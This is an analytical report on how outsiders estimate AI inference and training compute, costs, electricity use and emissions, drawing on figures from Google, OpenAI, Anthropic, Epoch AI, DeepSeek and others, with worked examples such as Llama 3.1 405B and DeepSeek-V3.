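Google has published the most detailed account of energy use by a working product. Elsworth, Huang and colleagues (2025) report that the median text prompt in the Gemini app uses 0.24 Wh in *Measuring the environmental impact of delivering AI at Google Scale*. They recorded power at the machines' power supplies and matched each machine to the models it was running, including small models that rank answers or route prompts. They added the energy used by machines kept idle for surges in demand, and about 10% for cooling and other building overhead. Counting mainly the active AI chips, as many other studies do, gives 0.10 Wh for the same prompt.

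The study leaves out training, data storage, the networks outside Google's data centres and users' own devices. It covers text prompts but not image or video generation. Because it reports a median, it also gives little idea of heavy use. If five prompts took 0.2, 0.2, 0.24, 1 and 12 Wh, the median would be 0.24 Wh and the average 2.7 Wh. Google's figure also goes out of date quickly. Elsworth and colleagues report that the energy used by the median prompt fell 33-fold in a year, which implies that it was about 8 Wh a year earlier.

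In June 2025 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote in a blog post, quoted by Willison (2025), that the average ChatGPT query uses about 0.34 Wh. Altman didn't define a query or state whether the number includes idle machines and cooling, so its closeness to Epoch AI's 0.3 Wh is weak confirmation. If he counted only active chips, and OpenAI's other energy use were in the same proportion to its chips' use as Google's, the full figure would be about 0.8 Wh.

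Outsiders can measure open models directly, but they have to choose how to run them. For Meta's Llama 3.1 with 70 billion parameters, Elsworth and colleagues found published results from about 580 to 3,600 prompts per kilowatt-hour, or 1.7 to 0.28 Wh per prompt. Much of the sixfold gap probably comes from how many requests are batched together. The AI Energy Score project runs one request at a time on H100s so that models are easy to compare, which leaves much of each chip's capacity unused. ML.ENERGY groups requests as a commercial service would. Neither project counts the energy used by idle reserve machines. AI Energy Score records only GPU energy, and suggests adding 30% for the rest of the server and a further 20% for the building.

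| Figure | Energy per answer | Included | Left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google, narrow count (2025) | 0.10 Wh, median | mainly active AI chips | host processors, idle machines, cooling |
| Google, full count (2025) | 0.24 Wh, median | all of the above | training, outside networks, images and video |
| OpenAI (2025) | 0.34 Wh, average | not stated | not stated |
| Llama 3.1 70B, outside tests | 0.28 to 1.7 Wh | mainly GPUs | idle reserve machines, training |
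| Epoch AI (2026) | about 0.6 Wh | answering, plus a share of development | heavier use on paid services |

The newest figure in the table is Epoch AI's estimate for a 100-word message to a free chatbot. It is twice Epoch AI's earlier estimate, but the two aren't comparable because the new one counts part of the energy used to develop the model toward each message.

None of these figures covers agents, but the Artificial Analysis test does, and it records power while the system is working. Mujtaba reports results of 2,600 agents per megawatt on H200s and 61,400 on GB300s, or about 385 watts and 16 watts per agent. Over the four-hour run in the example, an agent would use 1,600 Wh on H200s and 70 Wh on GB300s. The H200 figure is about twice the 830 Wh calculated from tokens, which is reasonably close given the guesses about utilization and model size. The test counts only the power of the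 GPUs and their memory, so total energy use would be higher on both chips.

In NVIDIA's own tests, Vera Rubin handled up to 30 times as much agent work per megawatt as the GB300. If that gain applied in full, the four-hour run would use about 2 Wh of GPU energy, less than a fifth of what the long reasoning answer uses on an H100.

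## Total inference compute and its share of a developer's chips

An outsider can estimate how much compute a developer uses to serve all its customers by multiplying the tokens its models process by the compute per token. Another way is to estimate how many chips the developer has and what share of them run inference. A third is to divide the developer's spending on computing by the price of a chip-hour.

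### Google's token counts

Google publishes a monthly token total for all its products. Pichai's *I/O 2026* (2026) gives 9.7 trillion tokens a month for May 2024, about 480 trillion for May 2025 and over 3.2 quadrillion for May 2026. Developers using Google's APIs accounted for roughly 19 billion tokens a minute in May 2026, or about a quarter of the total. API use had risen to nearly 32 billion tokens a minute by late October, according to Rijo's *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn* (2026). It was 7 billion a year earlier, according to Alphabet's *2025 Q3 Earnings Call* (2025).

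Processing 3.2 quadrillion tokens a month would take 6.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP, assuming 2 FLOP per active parameter per token and an average of 100 billion active parameters. Two months of this inference would exceed the nearly 10²⁷ FLOP reported for training GPT-6 Astra. With an average of 10 billion active parameters, inference would take 6.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP a month.

A rough hardware check suggests that 100 billion is too high. Doing 6.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP in a month would take about 2.5 million H100s running continuously at 10% of their 16-bit peak. Epoch AI estimates that Google DeepMind had access to the equivalent of about 1.6 million H100s in December 2025, including compute for research. Google has added chips since then, but the gap is large enough that probably either the average model is much smaller or Google counts many cached prompt tokens.

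Token counts from different models are hard to compare because the compute per token depends on the model's size. Developers also split text into tokens in different ways, and their totals may or may not include cached text, images and hidden reasoning.

Prices give some idea of how widely compute per token varies between models. Pichai told companies that process a trillion tokens a day that they could save over $1 billion a year by moving 80% of that work to Google's cheaper Gemini 3.5 Flash model. That is a saving of about $3.40 per million tokens moved. This was a sales pitch, and prices include profit, but if users moved to cheaper models, a sevenfold rise in Google's tokens could come with a much smaller rise in compute.

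### Epoch AI's chip estimates

In September 2026 Epoch AI launched a database that estimates how many chips five large developers can use, including chips they don't own. It measures each fleet in H100-equivalents, calculated by dividing the chips' combined 8-bit peak performance by the H100's 1,979 trillion FLOP/s. The table gives the December 2025 figures from Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026).

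| Developer | Main evidence | H100-equivalents | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | its own power figures | 1.74 million | 1.25 to 2.19 million |
| Google DeepMind | Google's chips and an assumed share | 1.58 million | 1.01 to 2.55 million |
| Anthropic | a rival's estimate of its power | 1.19 million | 0.84 to 1.72 million |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | Meta's chips and an assumed share | 1.00 million | 0.61 to 1.64 million |
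| SpaceXAI, formerly xAI | company statements about its data centres | 0.62 million | 0.55 to 0.70 million |

Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) starts its calculation for OpenAI from the company's statement that it had 1.9 gigawatts of computing capacity at the end of 2025. It adjusts this figure for rounding and other errors, and for a 10% chance that it includes cooling and other building power. The median estimate is 1.95 gigawatts.

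Epoch AI then works out which chips that power could run. OpenAI rents mostly NVIDIA chips on long contracts, so Epoch AI assumes the chips added each year matched the mix NVIDIA was selling about a quarter earlier. An H100 needs about 1,450 watts, including its share of the server and other equipment. The newer GB200 needs about 2,090 watts but has 2.5 times the H100's peak 8-bit performance. With OpenAI's presumed mix, one megawatt runs about 890 H100-equivalents, for a total of 1.74 million H100-equivalents.

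As a check, Epoch AI also estimated OpenAI's chip count from its reported cloud spending of $16.3 billion in 2025 and got 1.64 million. The estimates for the end of 2024 are further apart, at 506,000 chips based on spending and 384,000 based on power.

The evidence for Anthropic is weaker. Its figure of 1.4 gigawatts comes from a memo that OpenAI, a competitor, wrote for its own investors. Epoch AI assumes that about half of this power ran Amazon's Trainium2 chips, which do less arithmetic per watt than NVIDIA's newest chips, but raising the Trainium2 share from 20% to 80% lowers the estimate by only 15%. The power figure implies that Anthropic had about three-quarters of OpenAI's capacity, which is harder to reconcile with reports that it spent only 42% as much on cloud computing in 2025. Anthropic may have added much of its capacity late in the year or paid less per chip.

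For Google and Meta, the largest uncertainty is how each company divides its chips. Epoch AI estimates that Google owned about 5 million H100-equivalents, of which 69% were installed and running. Google has said that about half of its machine-learning compute goes to its cloud business. Epoch AI assumes that DeepMind's models used 35% of the cloud half and 57% of the other half, which is 46% of the running chips, or 1.58 million H100-equivalents. It acknowledges that this involves significant guesswork. For Meta, the equivalent guess is how compute is split between the AI lab and the systems that choose posts and advertisements.

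These are estimates of the chips a developer could use. Epoch AI does not model how heavily the chips are used, so converting the estimates into FLOP requires a guess about utilization. OpenAI's chips at the end of 2025 could do at most 1.1 × 10²⁹ 8-bit operations in a year. If they reached 5% to 20% of that peak and half of them ran inference, OpenAI's inference would be 2.7 × 10²⁷ to 1.1 × 10²⁸ FLOP a year, roughly 3 to 11 times the figure for training GPT-6 Astra.

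### Spending in company reports

Dividing a developer's rate of spending on cloud computing at a given moment by the rental price per chip gives the number of chips it is renting then. Anthropic reportedly spent $2.5 billion on cloud computing in 2024 and $6.8 billion in 2025. Because spending was rising quickly, Epoch AI estimates that it had reached a rate of about $3.6 billion a year by the end of 2024. At $1.95 per H100-equivalent per hour, that rate would pay for about 209,000 H100-equivalents running all year.

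Anthropic's 2026 prospectus for its public share sale gives more recent figures. It lists $8.945 billion in compute and infrastructure expense for the first half of the year, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026). Epoch AI's *Data Insights* puts the third quarter alone at nearly $10 billion.

The price of a chip-hour has become much harder to estimate. SpaceX agreed to rent Google 110,000 GPUs, or about 280,000 H100-equivalents, for $920 million a month from October 2026. That is about $4.50 per H100-equivalent per hour, more than twice the price Epoch AI used for Anthropic in 2024. Anthropic's third-quarter rate of $40 billion a year would pay for 2.3 million H100-equivalents at $2 an hour but only 1 million at $4.50. Anthropic already had more than 1 million at the end of 2025, so its average price must have been below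 $4.50.

The $8.945 billion covers all compute and infrastructure, so estimating inference spending also requires knowing inference's share of the total. Epoch AI estimated, as mentioned earlier, that Anthropic spent about 40% of its compute budget on inference in 2025. Inference spending for the first half of 2026 would be $3.6 billion at the same share, or $5.4 billion at 60%.

Spending plans can't replace these figures because they cover chips that Anthropic has yet to use. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) and *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), which puts the company's compute commitments at roughly $800 billion, both describe future capacity.

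Companies also account differently for the computing used when customers access their models through another company's cloud. Anthropic pays for this computing, which made up roughly 10% of its total in 2025. OpenAI did not pay for the chips Microsoft used to run OpenAI's models for Microsoft's customers, so they are probably missing from OpenAI's figures. Epoch AI estimates that including them could increase OpenAI's fleet by up to 25%.

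### Research, training and inference

OpenAI's split of compute spending between training, inference and research is the best documented. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI reportedly spent $3 billion on training compute in 2024, $1.8 billion on inference and $1 billion on research compute, whose cost it spread over several years. Epoch AI puts OpenAI's total R&D compute spending that year at about $5 billion, which implies that the full cost of research compute was closer to $2 billion.

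| OpenAI's compute spending | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Research and training | $5.0 billion (74%) | about $8 billion (50%) |
| Inference | $1.8 billion (26%) | about $8 billion (50%) |
| Total | $6.8 billion | $16.3 billion |

Inference spending therefore grew more than fourfold in a year, while R&D spending grew by about 60%. The even split for 2025 is approximate. In an analysis of whether GPT-5 made money, Epoch AI assumed that 40% of OpenAI's compute went to inference. But if Microsoft's chips added 25% to OpenAI's fleet and all of them ran inference, the share would rise from 50% to 60%.

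Epoch AI has no comparable split for Google DeepMind, Meta or SpaceXAI, but it tentatively infers that DeepMind used about 1 million H100-equivalents for R&D, based on the size of a cost category in Google's accounts that consists mainly of shared AI research. That would leave a little over a third of DeepMind's estimated chips for inference.

SemiAnalysis estimates that DeepMind's training uses about 40% of all Google's compute, which would be 1.4 million of the chips that Epoch AI thinks were running. If DeepMind has 1.58 million chips, the median estimate, only about 200,000 would be left to serve Gemini. At 10% of their 16-bit peak, these could process 3.2 quadrillion tokens a month only if the average token used about 8 billion active parameters. That is possible if small models handle most of Google's traffic or many of the tokens come from caches, but it seems more likely that DeepMind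 has more chips than the median estimate or uses fewer for training than SemiAnalysis estimates.

### Final runs against R&D compute

Most published training figures cover only the final run that produced a released model. Denain and Wu compared three companies to find out how much R&D spending these figures leave out. They matched each company's spending to the models it released one quarter later, because a developer pays for a model's training before releasing it.

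| Company | R&D compute spending | Spending period | Models released | Share on final runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | about $5 billion | 2024 | April 2024 to March 2025 | 9.6% |
| MiniMax | $141 million | October 2024 to September 2025 | 2025 | 22.6% |
| Z.ai | $216 million | July 2024 to June 2025 | October 2024 to September 2025 | 12.3% |

The one-quarter shift affects which models are included in the comparison. OpenAI released GPT-4.5 in February 2025, so counting only models released in 2024 would have left out one of its largest runs and made final runs' share look smaller. A single shift can't be right for every model, since some take much longer than a quarter to go from first experiment to release.

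MiniMax and Z.ai disclosed their R&D compute spending when they went public. Denain and Wu estimated the cost of the final training runs, mostly by converting Epoch AI's FLOP figures into GPU-hours and assuming a price of $1.50 to $3 an hour. They counted a base model's training only once, even if the company also released a fine-tuned version.

In dollars, the R&D total is about 10 times the final-run figure for OpenAI, 8 times for Z.ai and 4 times for MiniMax. The multiples are probably smaller in FLOP. Leaving out MiniMax's video models lowers final runs' share of its R&D total to 12.2% (90% interval: 6.4% to 23.5%). This understates the true share because the R&D total still includes the cost of developing those models.

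Denain and Wu suggest that a company behind the frontier can skip some experiments by learning from the leaders. MiniMax's higher share is consistent with this, but Z.ai's share isn't. MiniMax may also have shifted some of the work to another company's chips. According to Anthropic, MiniMax extracted over 13 million exchanges from Claude, and MiniMax's R&D total doesn't include the compute used to generate those answers.

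In 2024, final training runs took about 7% of OpenAI's total compute spending, which includes inference. The compute used in a final training run is therefore a reasonable guide to what a rival would need to repeat the run if it already knew the recipe, but a poor guide to how many chips the developer had.

### Why inference capacity grew faster than 8-bit compute

According to Epoch AI, capacity for running AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while 8-bit compute grew 2.6-fold. Both figures describe the same chips, but the first uses the Inference Performance Index, which accounts for memory and links between chips. The index therefore rates a GB300 as equivalent to about 25 H100s for agent work, compared with 2.5 when measured by 8-bit FLOP/s.

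The invented stock of chips in this table reproduces both growth rates.

| Chips | 8-bit compute, in H100s | Agent capacity, in H100s |
|---|---|---|
| 620 H100s | 620 | 620 |
| 152 GB300s | 380 | 3,800 |
| Total at the start | 1,000 | 4,420 |
| 640 GB300s added during the year | 1,600 | 16,000 |
| Total at the end | 2,600 | 20,420 |
| Growth | 2.6-fold | 4.6-fold |

If the starting stock had been all H100s, the same purchases would have raised agent capacity 17-fold. Growth measured by the index is therefore fastest when a new kind of chip first arrives, and it slows as that chip comes to make up most of the stock.

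Capacity also differs from use. The number of tokens Google processed each month grew sevenfold in the year to May 2026, faster than Epoch AI's measure of the world's agent capacity. This may be because Google gave inference a larger share of its chips, ran smaller models or reused more cached text.

### Inference inside research and training

Splitting a developer's compute into training and inference is difficult because much of the work of building a model is itself inference. Developers run models to generate reinforcement learning rollouts and synthetic training data, and to power the coding agents their own researchers use. Suppose a developer has a million H100-equivalents and divides them as follows.

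| Work | H100-equivalents | Purpose | Arithmetic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answering customers | 500,000 | serving | inference |
| Writing rollouts and synthetic data | 200,000 | R&D | inference |
| Running its researchers' coding agents | 50,000 | R&D | inference |
| Updating weights, including in experiments | 250,000 | R&D | training |

Inference takes 50% of the chips if it means serving customers, and 75% if it means all use of a model to generate output, including synthetic data and training rollouts. Epoch AI's splits use the first definition, and Denain and Wu count synthetic data as R&D. Chip designs tend to follow the second. Google's latest AI chips come in one version for large-scale pre-training and another for inference. If Google runs rollouts on the inference version, the number of those chips would overstate the compute it uses to serve customers.

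Internal agents are a growing part of the overlap between inference and R&D compute. Pichai reported that token use in Google's own AI developer tools rose from half a trillion a day in March 2026 to more than three trillion in May. That is about 90 trillion a month, or 3% of Google's published total. Five more doublings would bring it to 2.9 quadrillion, nearly the whole total for May. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, valued at the prices customers pay, was recently doubling about every month. Adding a token-based inference total to a developer's R&D compute may therefore count these agents twice.

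The same chips can also switch between training and inference during the day. Anthropic schedules training around peak hours to reduce costs, according to a source cited in Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026). Inference's share of the chips would then be higher on a weekday afternoon than overnight, so the estimate has to average over weeks or months.

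## Converting training compute into money and energy

Developers pay for chips, for the hours the chips run and for electricity. Converting a FLOP figure into money or energy therefore starts with chip-hours:

chip-hours = FLOP ÷ (peak FLOP/s × utilization × 3,600)

If a developer publishes its chip-hours, an estimator can skip this step and avoid guessing utilization. The estimator still needs the cost and electricity use of each chip-hour.

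### Renting chips or wearing them out

The rental method uses market prices:

cost = chip-hours × rental price per chip-hour

It estimates what a company with no chips of its own would pay to repeat the run.

A developer that bought its chips still has them after the run, but they are worth less. The amortized method charges the run for that loss of value and adds electricity:

cost = value of one chip at the start × yearly loss of value × chip-hours ÷ 8,760 + electricity

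The 8,760 is the number of hours in a year. Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024), in *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models*, estimated how much value a chip loses each year from how fast newer chips improve. Performance per dollar had been growing by about 38% a year, so a chip bought a year before the run starts is worth 72% of its price by then. A straight-line approximation puts the loss over a year of training at about 32% of the starting value. The exact figure is 28%, but the approximation is close enough for runs of a few months. To include a chip's share of the server and network in its value, they multiplied the price of a bare GPU by 1.64 and then by 1.23.

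A third method estimates the cost of developing the model, not just the final run. It multiplies the final run's chip-hours by 1.2 to 4 to allow for experiments and failures, then adds pay:

staff cost = contributors × share of their time × yearly pay × years

With the study's median assumptions of 20% of each person's time and $330,000 a year, 300 contributors would cost about $20 million a year.

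### What frontier models cost

Cottier and colleagues applied the first two methods to models released between October 2015 and the end of 2023 that were among the ten most compute-intensive of their time. The amortized cost of the final run grew 2.4-fold a year across 41 models, with a 90% interval of 2.0 to 2.9. Cost estimates based on rental prices grew at almost the same rate, 2.5-fold a year, but were about twice as high on average. They recommend the amortized method for individual frontier models because the developers usually own their chips or negotiate private rates.

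GPT-4 was the most expensive model in the study, at $40 million amortized. Buying the hardware that trained it would have cost about $800 million. On average, chips made up 44% of the amortized cost, other server components 29%, networking 17% and electricity 9%. The study also estimated the total development cost of four models, including GPT-4 and Google's Gemini Ultra. Counting company shares given to staff, staff accounted for 29% to 49% of that total and electricity for 2% to 6%.

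Only two models had independent cost figures to check the estimates against. Meta logged 793.5 hours at $2,500 an hour, or $1.98 million, for its OPT-175B model. The rental method gave $1.5 million and the amortized method $0.7 million. For BLOOM, an open model from an international research collaboration, the budget implies about $1.2 million for the final run, between the amortized estimate of $0.8 million and the rental estimate of $2 million.

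The study's allowance for experiments now looks too small. Morrison, Smith and Strubell (2026) report in *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* that the final runs for Olmo 3, a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI, used 1.49 million GPU-hours out of a total of 8.34 million. The total was 5.6 times the final runs, above the study's range of 1.2 to 4. Denain and Wu's estimates for three companies imply a ratio of 4 to 10.

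Training costs for frontier models are now rising 3.5-fold a year, according to Epoch AI's dashboard. This is consistent with its other trends, since fivefold growth in compute divided by a 49% yearly gain in chip performance per dollar gives 3.4-fold growth in cost. But a chart in Poleg's *The price of the frontier*, which runs to July 2026, shows that the cost of the most expensive run in Epoch AI's database has risen only about tenfold since GPT-4. It would have risen about 65-fold at 3.5-fold a year, and about 18-fold at 2.4-fold a year. The database can only include models whose compute someone has estimated, so the most expensive recent runs may be missing. A run of 10²⁷ FLOP, roughly the figure reported for GPT-6 Astra, would cost $1.6 billion on H100s at 35% utilization and $2 per GPU-hour. Newer chips or 8-bit training would lower that.

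The best-documented recent estimate is for Grok 4. Epoch AI estimates that its training used 246 million H100-hours, and both methods give a cost of $490 million. The agreement is weak evidence that the total is right, because both calculations use the same chip-hours. Epoch AI inferred those from details of Grok 3 and from xAI's public statements, which Epoch AI describes as often vague.

### Llama 3.1 405B in dollars

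Meta reported using 30.84 million H100 chip-hours to train this model, so only the prices are uncertain. The amortized method here assumes that an eight-chip server cost $300,000, or $37,500 per chip. Networking brings this to about $46,000 per chip. If the chips were six months old when training began, each was worth about $39,000 and would lose $12,600 of that value over a year of training. The run used 3,520 chip-years, which comes to $44 million. Electricity adds about $3 million at $0.10 per kilowatt-hour (kWh), using the 32 gigawatt-hours (GWh) calculated below.

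| Method | Price assumed | Cost of the run |
|---|---|---|
| Rental | $2 per chip-hour | $62 million |
| Rental, range used by Denain and Wu | $1.50 to $3 | $46 to $93 million |
| Rental, SpaceX's 2026 price to Google | $4.50 | $139 million |
| Amortized hardware plus electricity | $46,000 per chip | $48 million |
| Ownership, 2026 estimate | $1.17 per chip-hour | $36 million |

The last row uses a figure for large cloud companies from SemiAnalysis' *DeepSeekv4 Pro 0813 1.6T · Performance per Dollar*, a page of chip benchmarks. Epoch AI's own estimate for Llama 3 is probably about $54 million, since Ukrainska Pravda's *Training the Grok 4 AI cost $490 million* reports that Grok 4 cost nine times as much.

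The $48 million figure is closest to what the run cost Meta, which already had the chips. A newcomer that couldn't rent chips would need about $750 million to buy 16,384 of them at the same price. Some laws use dollar thresholds, so the choice between these figures can have legal consequences.

The rental row at $4.50 also shows a weakness in the amortized method, which assumes that chips lose value steadily as better ones arrive. Rents per unit of computing power more than doubled between 2024 and that 2026 deal. When chips are scarce, an old H100 can be worth much more than the method implies, and the developer gives up more rental income by training on it.

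### DeepSeek-V3: $5.6 million or $1.6 billion

DeepSeek's technical report on DeepSeek-V3 (2024) puts the cost of training at $5.576 million, based on 2.788 million H800-hours at an assumed rent of $2 an hour. This is a rental-method estimate, not the amount DeepSeek paid. Pre-training accounts for $5.328 million, training on longer texts for $238,000 and post-training for $10,000. The total excludes "prior research and ablation experiments on architectures, algorithms, or data". (An ablation experiment removes or changes one part of a model to measure its effect.)

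The number became famous in January 2025, when the release of R1, which DeepSeek built on V3, sent technology shares down. Many readers took it as the cost of building a frontier model or running the company. Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025) rejected that reading in *DeepSeek Debates*, a SemiAnalysis article. They estimated that DeepSeek's servers had cost about $1.6 billion, plus $944 million to operate, and were confident that the company had spent over $500 million on GPUs.

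They based their total on the size of the fleet. They believed DeepSeek had access to about 50,000 GPUs of the H100's generation, which it shared with High-Flyer, the Chinese hedge fund that created the company. High-Flyer had also bought 10,000 older A100s in 2021. The two companies used the chips for trading, research, training and serving customers. The article doesn't explain how they estimated the fleet size, so the $1.6 billion figure is much less certain than DeepSeek's chip-hour count.

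Epoch AI checked the smaller figure by looking at the GPU utilization it implied. DeepSeek reported 180,000 GPU-hours per trillion tokens, or 2.66 million GPU-hours for 14.8 trillion tokens. That utilization was ordinary for a model of this type, and Epoch AI found no sign of under-reporting and concluded that the cost was, if anything, high. It noted that the figure omits experiments and staff.

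Both figures can be right because DeepSeek's covers a single run and SemiAnalysis' covers the company's whole GPU fleet. The amortized method connects them by assigning the run its share of the fleet's cost. A fleet of 50,000 GPUs supplies 438 million chip-hours a year, and DeepSeek-V3 used 0.64% of that. If $1.6 billion of servers lose 32% of their value in a year, the run's share is $3.3 million. Even if the whole $944 million in operating costs fell in one year, 0.64% of it would add only $6 million. Based on SemiAnalysis' totals, the run therefore cost between $3 million and $9 million, a range that includes DeepSeek's figure.

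Patel and colleagues also objected that the $5.6 million omits the cost of owning the hardware. That objection is weaker, because the rent has to cover the price of the chips. Their point about research is stronger. If DeepSeek's final runs took 10% to 23% of its R&D compute spending, as at the three companies Denain and Wu studied, a $5.6 million run would mean it spent $25 million to $58 million on R&D compute. This rough range is probably the best guide to what a rival would spend to develop such a model from scratch, before staff costs.

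The $294,000 figure for R1, which excludes the cost of training the base model, caused the same confusion. CTV News' *China's DeepSeek says its hit AI model cost just US$294,000 to train* reported it alongside a 2023 remark by OpenAI's Sam Altman that training foundation models had cost "much more" than $100 million.

### From chip-hours to electricity

Epoch AI estimates the power drawn by a training run with four factors:

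power = site overhead × server overhead × power per chip × number of chips

Site overhead, or power usage effectiveness (PUE), is the electricity a data centre uses divided by the electricity that reaches its computers. The difference goes mostly to cooling and power conversion. Epoch AI uses 1.08 for 2025, based on Google's disclosures. Server overhead covers processors, memory, fans and other parts around the GPUs. An eight-GPU H100 server is rated at 10.2 kilowatts, and its GPUs account for 5.6 kilowatts (8 × 700 watts), so the factor is 1.82.

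Training Llama 3.1 405B took 30.84 million chip-hours, which at 700 watts per chip comes to 21.6 GWh for the chips alone. Multiplying by 1.82 and by a site overhead of 1.08 gives 42 GWh for the whole site, an upper bound if the site is as efficient as Epoch AI assumes. The bound would be 47 GWh with a site overhead of 1.2, which Morrison and colleagues obtained for the Texas data centre where they trained Olmo 3.

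The real total was probably lower because a rating is the maximum power that the cooling and wiring must handle. GPUs draw less while they wait for memory or other chips, and the parts of a server rarely all peak together. *Empirically-Calibrated H100 Node Power Models for Reducing Uncertainty* (Newkirk, Fernandez and colleagues, 2025) combined measurements from Brookhaven National Laboratory in the US with public benchmark data. Across nine training workloads, the highest average power draw was 7.79 kW per server, or 76% of the rating. Even in a stress test with every GPU and CPU at full load, a server drew only 8.4 kW. In the paper's tests, estimates from rated power were off by 27% to 37%.

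The table applies different measurements and assumptions to Llama's chip-hours.

| Basis for the estimate | kWh per H100-hour | Llama 3.1 405B |
|---|---|---|
| Chips alone, rated power | 0.70 | 21.6 GWh |
| Metered use of a French supercomputer, whole site | 0.90 | 28 GWh |
| Newkirk and colleagues' highest server average, plus 8% for the site | 1.05 | 32 GWh |
| Epoch AI's assumptions for Grok 4 | 1.28 | 39 GWh |
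| Olmo 3 final runs, measured GPU power plus overheads | 1.31 | 40 GWh |
| Epoch AI's formula, rated power | 1.38 | 42 GWh |

*Life Cycle Assessment of Pre-training the Lucie 7B Open-Source Large Language Model* (Léobet, Lavallée and Lorré, 2026) gives the French figure. The H100 section of the Jean Zay supercomputer used 10.3 GWh a year, including cooling and storage, for 11.4 million GPU-hours. Other researchers share the machine, and their programs may use the chips less intensively than language model training does.

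The energy figure for Olmo 3 is the closest thing to a published measurement by a developer. Morrison and colleagues recorded GPU power several times a second and reported 1,947 megawatt-hours for the final runs. That is about 630 watts per GPU, or 90% of the rated power, which suggests that the usual assumption of 75% is too low for some runs. They measured only the GPUs and estimated the total by multiplying by 1.74 for other equipment and by 1.2 for site overhead.

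Their data also show that one energy figure per chip-hour doesn't suit every stage of training. During reinforcement learning, the GPUs writing rollouts drew about 600 watts each, while those updating the weights drew only 130 to 220 watts because they spent about 75% of their time waiting. *Evaluating MFU as a Proxy for GPU Power for Energy-Aware Simulation* offers a way to adjust for this. In nearly 3,000 runs on six types of GPU, power rose linearly with MFU when arithmetic rather than memory limited speed. Each combination of GPU, number format and batch size needed its own linear fit, so an outsider would have to know all three to estimate power this way.

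Leaving out the server causes a larger error than any of these adjustments. For DeepSeek-V3, *Sustainable Open-Source AI Requires Tracking the Cumulative Footprint of Derivatives* (2026) assumes 350 watts per GPU and adds nothing for the rest of the server, which gives 1.0 GWh before site overhead. Epoch AI's formula gives 3.8 GWh for the same chip-hours.

Carbon emissions equal energy use multiplied by the electricity supply's emissions per kWh, which range from about 0.1 kg on mostly hydropower grids to over 0.6 kg on mostly coal grids. Meta reports 8,930 tonnes for Llama 3.1 405B on a "location-based" count, which uses the local grid's emissions, and zero on a "market-based" count. According to NVIDIA's copy of the model card, the zero reflects Meta's purchases of renewable energy to match all its electricity use. Dividing 8,930 tonnes by the 21.6 GWh for the chips gives 0.41 kg per kWh,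 so Meta's figure probably covers little beyond the chips. At the same rate, 42 GWh would emit about 17,600 tonnes. Manufacturing accounts for a larger share of emissions where electricity is clean. Léobet and colleagues attribute 21 tonnes to the French language model Lucie 7B, 46% of them from making and maintaining the equipment. Estimates for the same model can differ widely. Epoch AI puts Grok 4's training at 154,000 tonnes, assuming natural gas, while Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) gives 72,816.

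### Working back to FLOP

An outsider who knows only the cost of a run can reverse the calculation:

FLOP = (cost ÷ price per chip-hour) × 3,600 × peak FLOP/s × utilization

DeepSeek-V3 is a good test of the formula because its compute can also be estimated from its architecture. A cost of $5.576 million, with Denain and Wu's ranges of $1.50 to $3 an hour and 15% to 35% utilization, gives between 1.0 × 10²⁴ and 4.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The architecture-based estimate of 3.3 × 10²⁴ falls inside that range. But the formula only works with the right kind of cost. Entering SemiAnalysis's $1.6 billion, at $2 an hour and 33% utilization, would give 9 × 10²⁶ FLOP, almost 300 times too much.

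Working backwards can also expose a conflict between published estimates. Epoch AI estimates that training Grok 4 took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP and 246 million H100-hours, which together imply that the chips ran at 57% of their 16-bit peak. That is above the usual range, and reinforcement learning normally lowers utilization. If Grok 4 was trained in 8-bit formats, utilization would be 29% of the 8-bit peak. Otherwise, either the FLOP estimate is too high or the chip-hour estimate is too low.

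Electricity is a better starting point than money if the chip type is known, because the whole-site figures in the table run from 0.90 to 1.38 kWh per H100-hour, a factor of 1.5, while the prices used for Llama run from $1.17 to $4.50, a factor of almost four. Suppose a site used 40 GWh to train one model on H100s. At 0.90 to 1.38 kWh per hour, the chips ran for 29 to 44 million hours, and at 30% to 50% utilization they did between 3.1 × 10²⁵ and 7.9 × 10²⁵ FLOP. This estimate would be too high if the site also served customers, and too low by a factor of about 1.7 if the chips were GB200s, which do that much more 8-bit arithmetic per watt.

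The formula multiplies its inputs, so their errors multiply too. Cottier and colleagues treat a GPU's price as uncertain by a factor of two and the training chip-hours by a factor of three. If both errors were in the same direction, the cost could be wrong by a factor of six. Independent errors often partly cancel, and combining these two statistically gives a factor of about 3.7, in line with the study's own margin of three or four for models trained on GPUs.

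Errors that affect every model in the same way don't cancel when the models' costs are added up. To estimate the total cost of a company's models, Denain and Wu ran 50,000 simulations. In each one, they drew a single price and a single utilization rate and applied them to all the models, because market conditions would affect the whole group. Drawing separate values for each model would have made the total look more certain than it was.

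## What developers disclose and how outsiders estimate the rest

Every method described so far needs at least one reliable input, such as a token count, a chip-hour total or a cost. Developers that release their models' weights often publish these inputs, but those that only sell access mostly don't.

Meta, DeepSeek and Reflection all gave chip counts, running times and token counts for their open models, so this report uses Llama 3.1 405B, DeepSeek-V3 and Beam as worked examples. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025), a study of the compute behind individual training techniques, chose Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 partly because their developers had described the training extensively. Ritchie charts the leading closed models over time and finds no company-reported training figure for any of them.

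Disclosure in general is getting worse. The Foundation Model Transparency Index scores companies out of 100 on what they reveal about their flagship models, including training data, risk mitigation and economic impact. In December 2025, Stanford (2025) reported that transparency across the 13 companies in the latest edition had declined since 2024, and Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the decline* describes an industry that withholds key information. The index covers far more than compute, so Ritchie's chart is more direct evidence on training figures.

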